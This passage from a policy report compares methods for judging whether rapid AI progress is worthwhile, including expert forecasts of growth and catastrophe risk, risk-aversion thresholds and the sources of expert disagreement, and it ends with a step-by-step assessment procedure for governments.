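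Combining estimates from two groups of people adds a further problem. An assessor can partly avoid it by taking the growth forecasts from the panel too. The panel's experts expected growth of 2.3% to 2.5% under slow progress and 4.0% to 5.0% under rapid progress. With these forecasts and a coefficient of 2, the extra growth is worth about $213,000, and the death toll at which slow progress becomes better rises from 40% to 53%.

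There may also be double counting. Some of the economists considered unrest and existential risk as possible drags on growth, so their forecasts may already include part of the harm. In one model by Growiec and Prettner, the risk of extinction rises with consumption, so an assessor cannot treat growth and danger as separate effects. The panel's forecasts are also conditional rather than causal, so a policy that slowed AI would not necessarily remove the whole 4 points.

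The forecasts are also less certain than the medians suggest. Under rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would fall below 1.0%, which is half the median growth forecast under slow progress.

The death toll is the largest gap in the calculation. An event that killed 11% of people and one that killed everyone would both count as a catastrophe in the panel's survey, but people could rebuild only after the first. In an earlier tournament, the same institute asked about extinction separately, as its research director explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. If a third of catastrophes were extinctions and the rest killed 10% of people, the average toll would be 40%, the point at which the verdict changes with a coefficient of 2, even before giving any weight to future generations.

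### The methods compared

The table sets each method against the seven questions that every assessment has to answer, and adds its verdict on rapid progress.

| | ABCD analysis | Impact assessment | Trials | UK scenarios | Expert surveys | Cost-benefit models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | Any subject | One system | One use of AI | Whole futures | Particular outcomes | A choice, such as when to launch |
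| Compared with what? | Not specified | Often the current service | Similar people without it | Other scenarios | Often slower progress | A world without the AI, or a delay |
| Which effects count? | Whatever the group lists | Mostly harms | Those researchers measure | Economy, security and daily life | Those in the questions | Mainly income and lives |
| How likely? | Rated 1 to 3 | Partly reflected in points | Estimated from data | Not estimated | Percentages | Assumed or borrowed |
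| How large? | Weights and ratings | Points or descriptions | Test scores and similar | Descriptions and 1–5 scales | Deaths, dollars, years | Money or well-being |
| Who gains or loses? | Only if the group records it | Affected groups | Sometimes measured | Described | Some questions | Often an average person |
| How do effects combine? | Scores added up | Level of safeguards | They don't | They don't | They don't | Expected welfare |
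| Is rapid progress better? | Yes, narrowly | Cannot answer | Cannot answer | No ranking | No ranking | Depends on death toll and values |

### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement is about facts. The panel's forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But they disagreed on whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Researchers could study this by looking at how quickly governments have responded to disasters caused by other technologies.

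The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The two groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much towards the other. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but one of the best was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1 point.

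Their views were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as very low well-being. The sceptics then gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would cause severe harm and what kind of harm it would be.

Definitions can also make experts appear to disagree. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, respondents judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The panel's median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 1%, even under rapid progress. Both forecasts could be right, because the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, while the panel's definition requires over 800 million deaths.

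The answer also depends on whose benefits and harms are counted. The growth figures and the $10 million value of a life are for the United States, but most victims of a global catastrophe would live elsewhere. The panel expects poorer countries to gain less growth from rapid progress than rich ones, so people in poorer countries would bear the same risk for a smaller benefit. For a government that can only delay its own companies, the right baseline for rapid progress at home is rapid progress led by another country, and the 4-point difference in risk would not apply.

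Even people who agree on all of this may follow different decision rules. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs accept large risks because they are not very risk averse. Someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would prefer rapid progress unless a catastrophe killed at least 62% of people. At a coefficient of 3, the threshold falls to 27%. A person who believes nobody may impose an extra 0.1% risk of death on others would reject rapid progress at any level of growth.

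Two people can find the source of their disagreement by starting from the same calculation and swapping one input at a time. If swapping their probabilities reverses the conclusion, they should look for evidence about those probabilities. If the conclusion reverses only when one of them replaces average consumption with the typical household's income, more research on AI safety won't settle their dispute, but a tax that shared the gains might.

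### Which method for which decision

A department that wants to buy an AI system does best to start with an impact assessment, then run a trial if the benefits are uncertain. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs tests of dangerous abilities and an estimate of marginal risk. Governments may soon make more of these decisions. The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030.

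Scenarios suit plans that must work whether progress is fast or slow, such as a programme for retraining workers. Swing weights help narrow a list of options whose effects are hard to value in money. An unscored ABCD table is enough for a first discussion. A decision to speed up or slow down AI across a country needs forecasts and a cost-benefit model, because it involves weighing the chance of a catastrophe against the benefits.

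Large decisions usually need more than one method, and some organisations already combine them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and then forecast AI risks and the effects of policies. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built its scenarios with morphological analysis and groups of experts, though it does not present its approach as something everyone can copy.

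A government considering whether to slow AI development could proceed in this order:

1. Define the options and the baseline, and agree on any limits that no benefit may override.
2. List the effects under ABCD headings without scores, and record who would experience each one.
3. Replace guesses with measured effects where trials exist, and check whether those effects would still apply to more capable systems.
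4. Write scenarios for the uncertainties that remain, including some with the same AI abilities but different policies.
5. Ask the same forecasters for the probability of each scenario and for the outcomes within it. For a catastrophe, ask how many people would die as well as how likely it is.
6. Calculate the result separately for each forecaster, then report the average and the spread.
7. Find the switching values, and show separately who gains and who loses.
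8. If the government goes ahead, assess each important system before use and repeat the forecasts as evidence arrives.

The fifth and sixth steps avoid multiplying one group's median by another's. Officials can also return to the fifth step after the seventh. In the joint calculation, the verdict changes at a death toll between 27% and 99%, depending on risk aversion. A question about how many people a catastrophe would kill would therefore be more useful in the panel's next survey than a request for another growth forecast.
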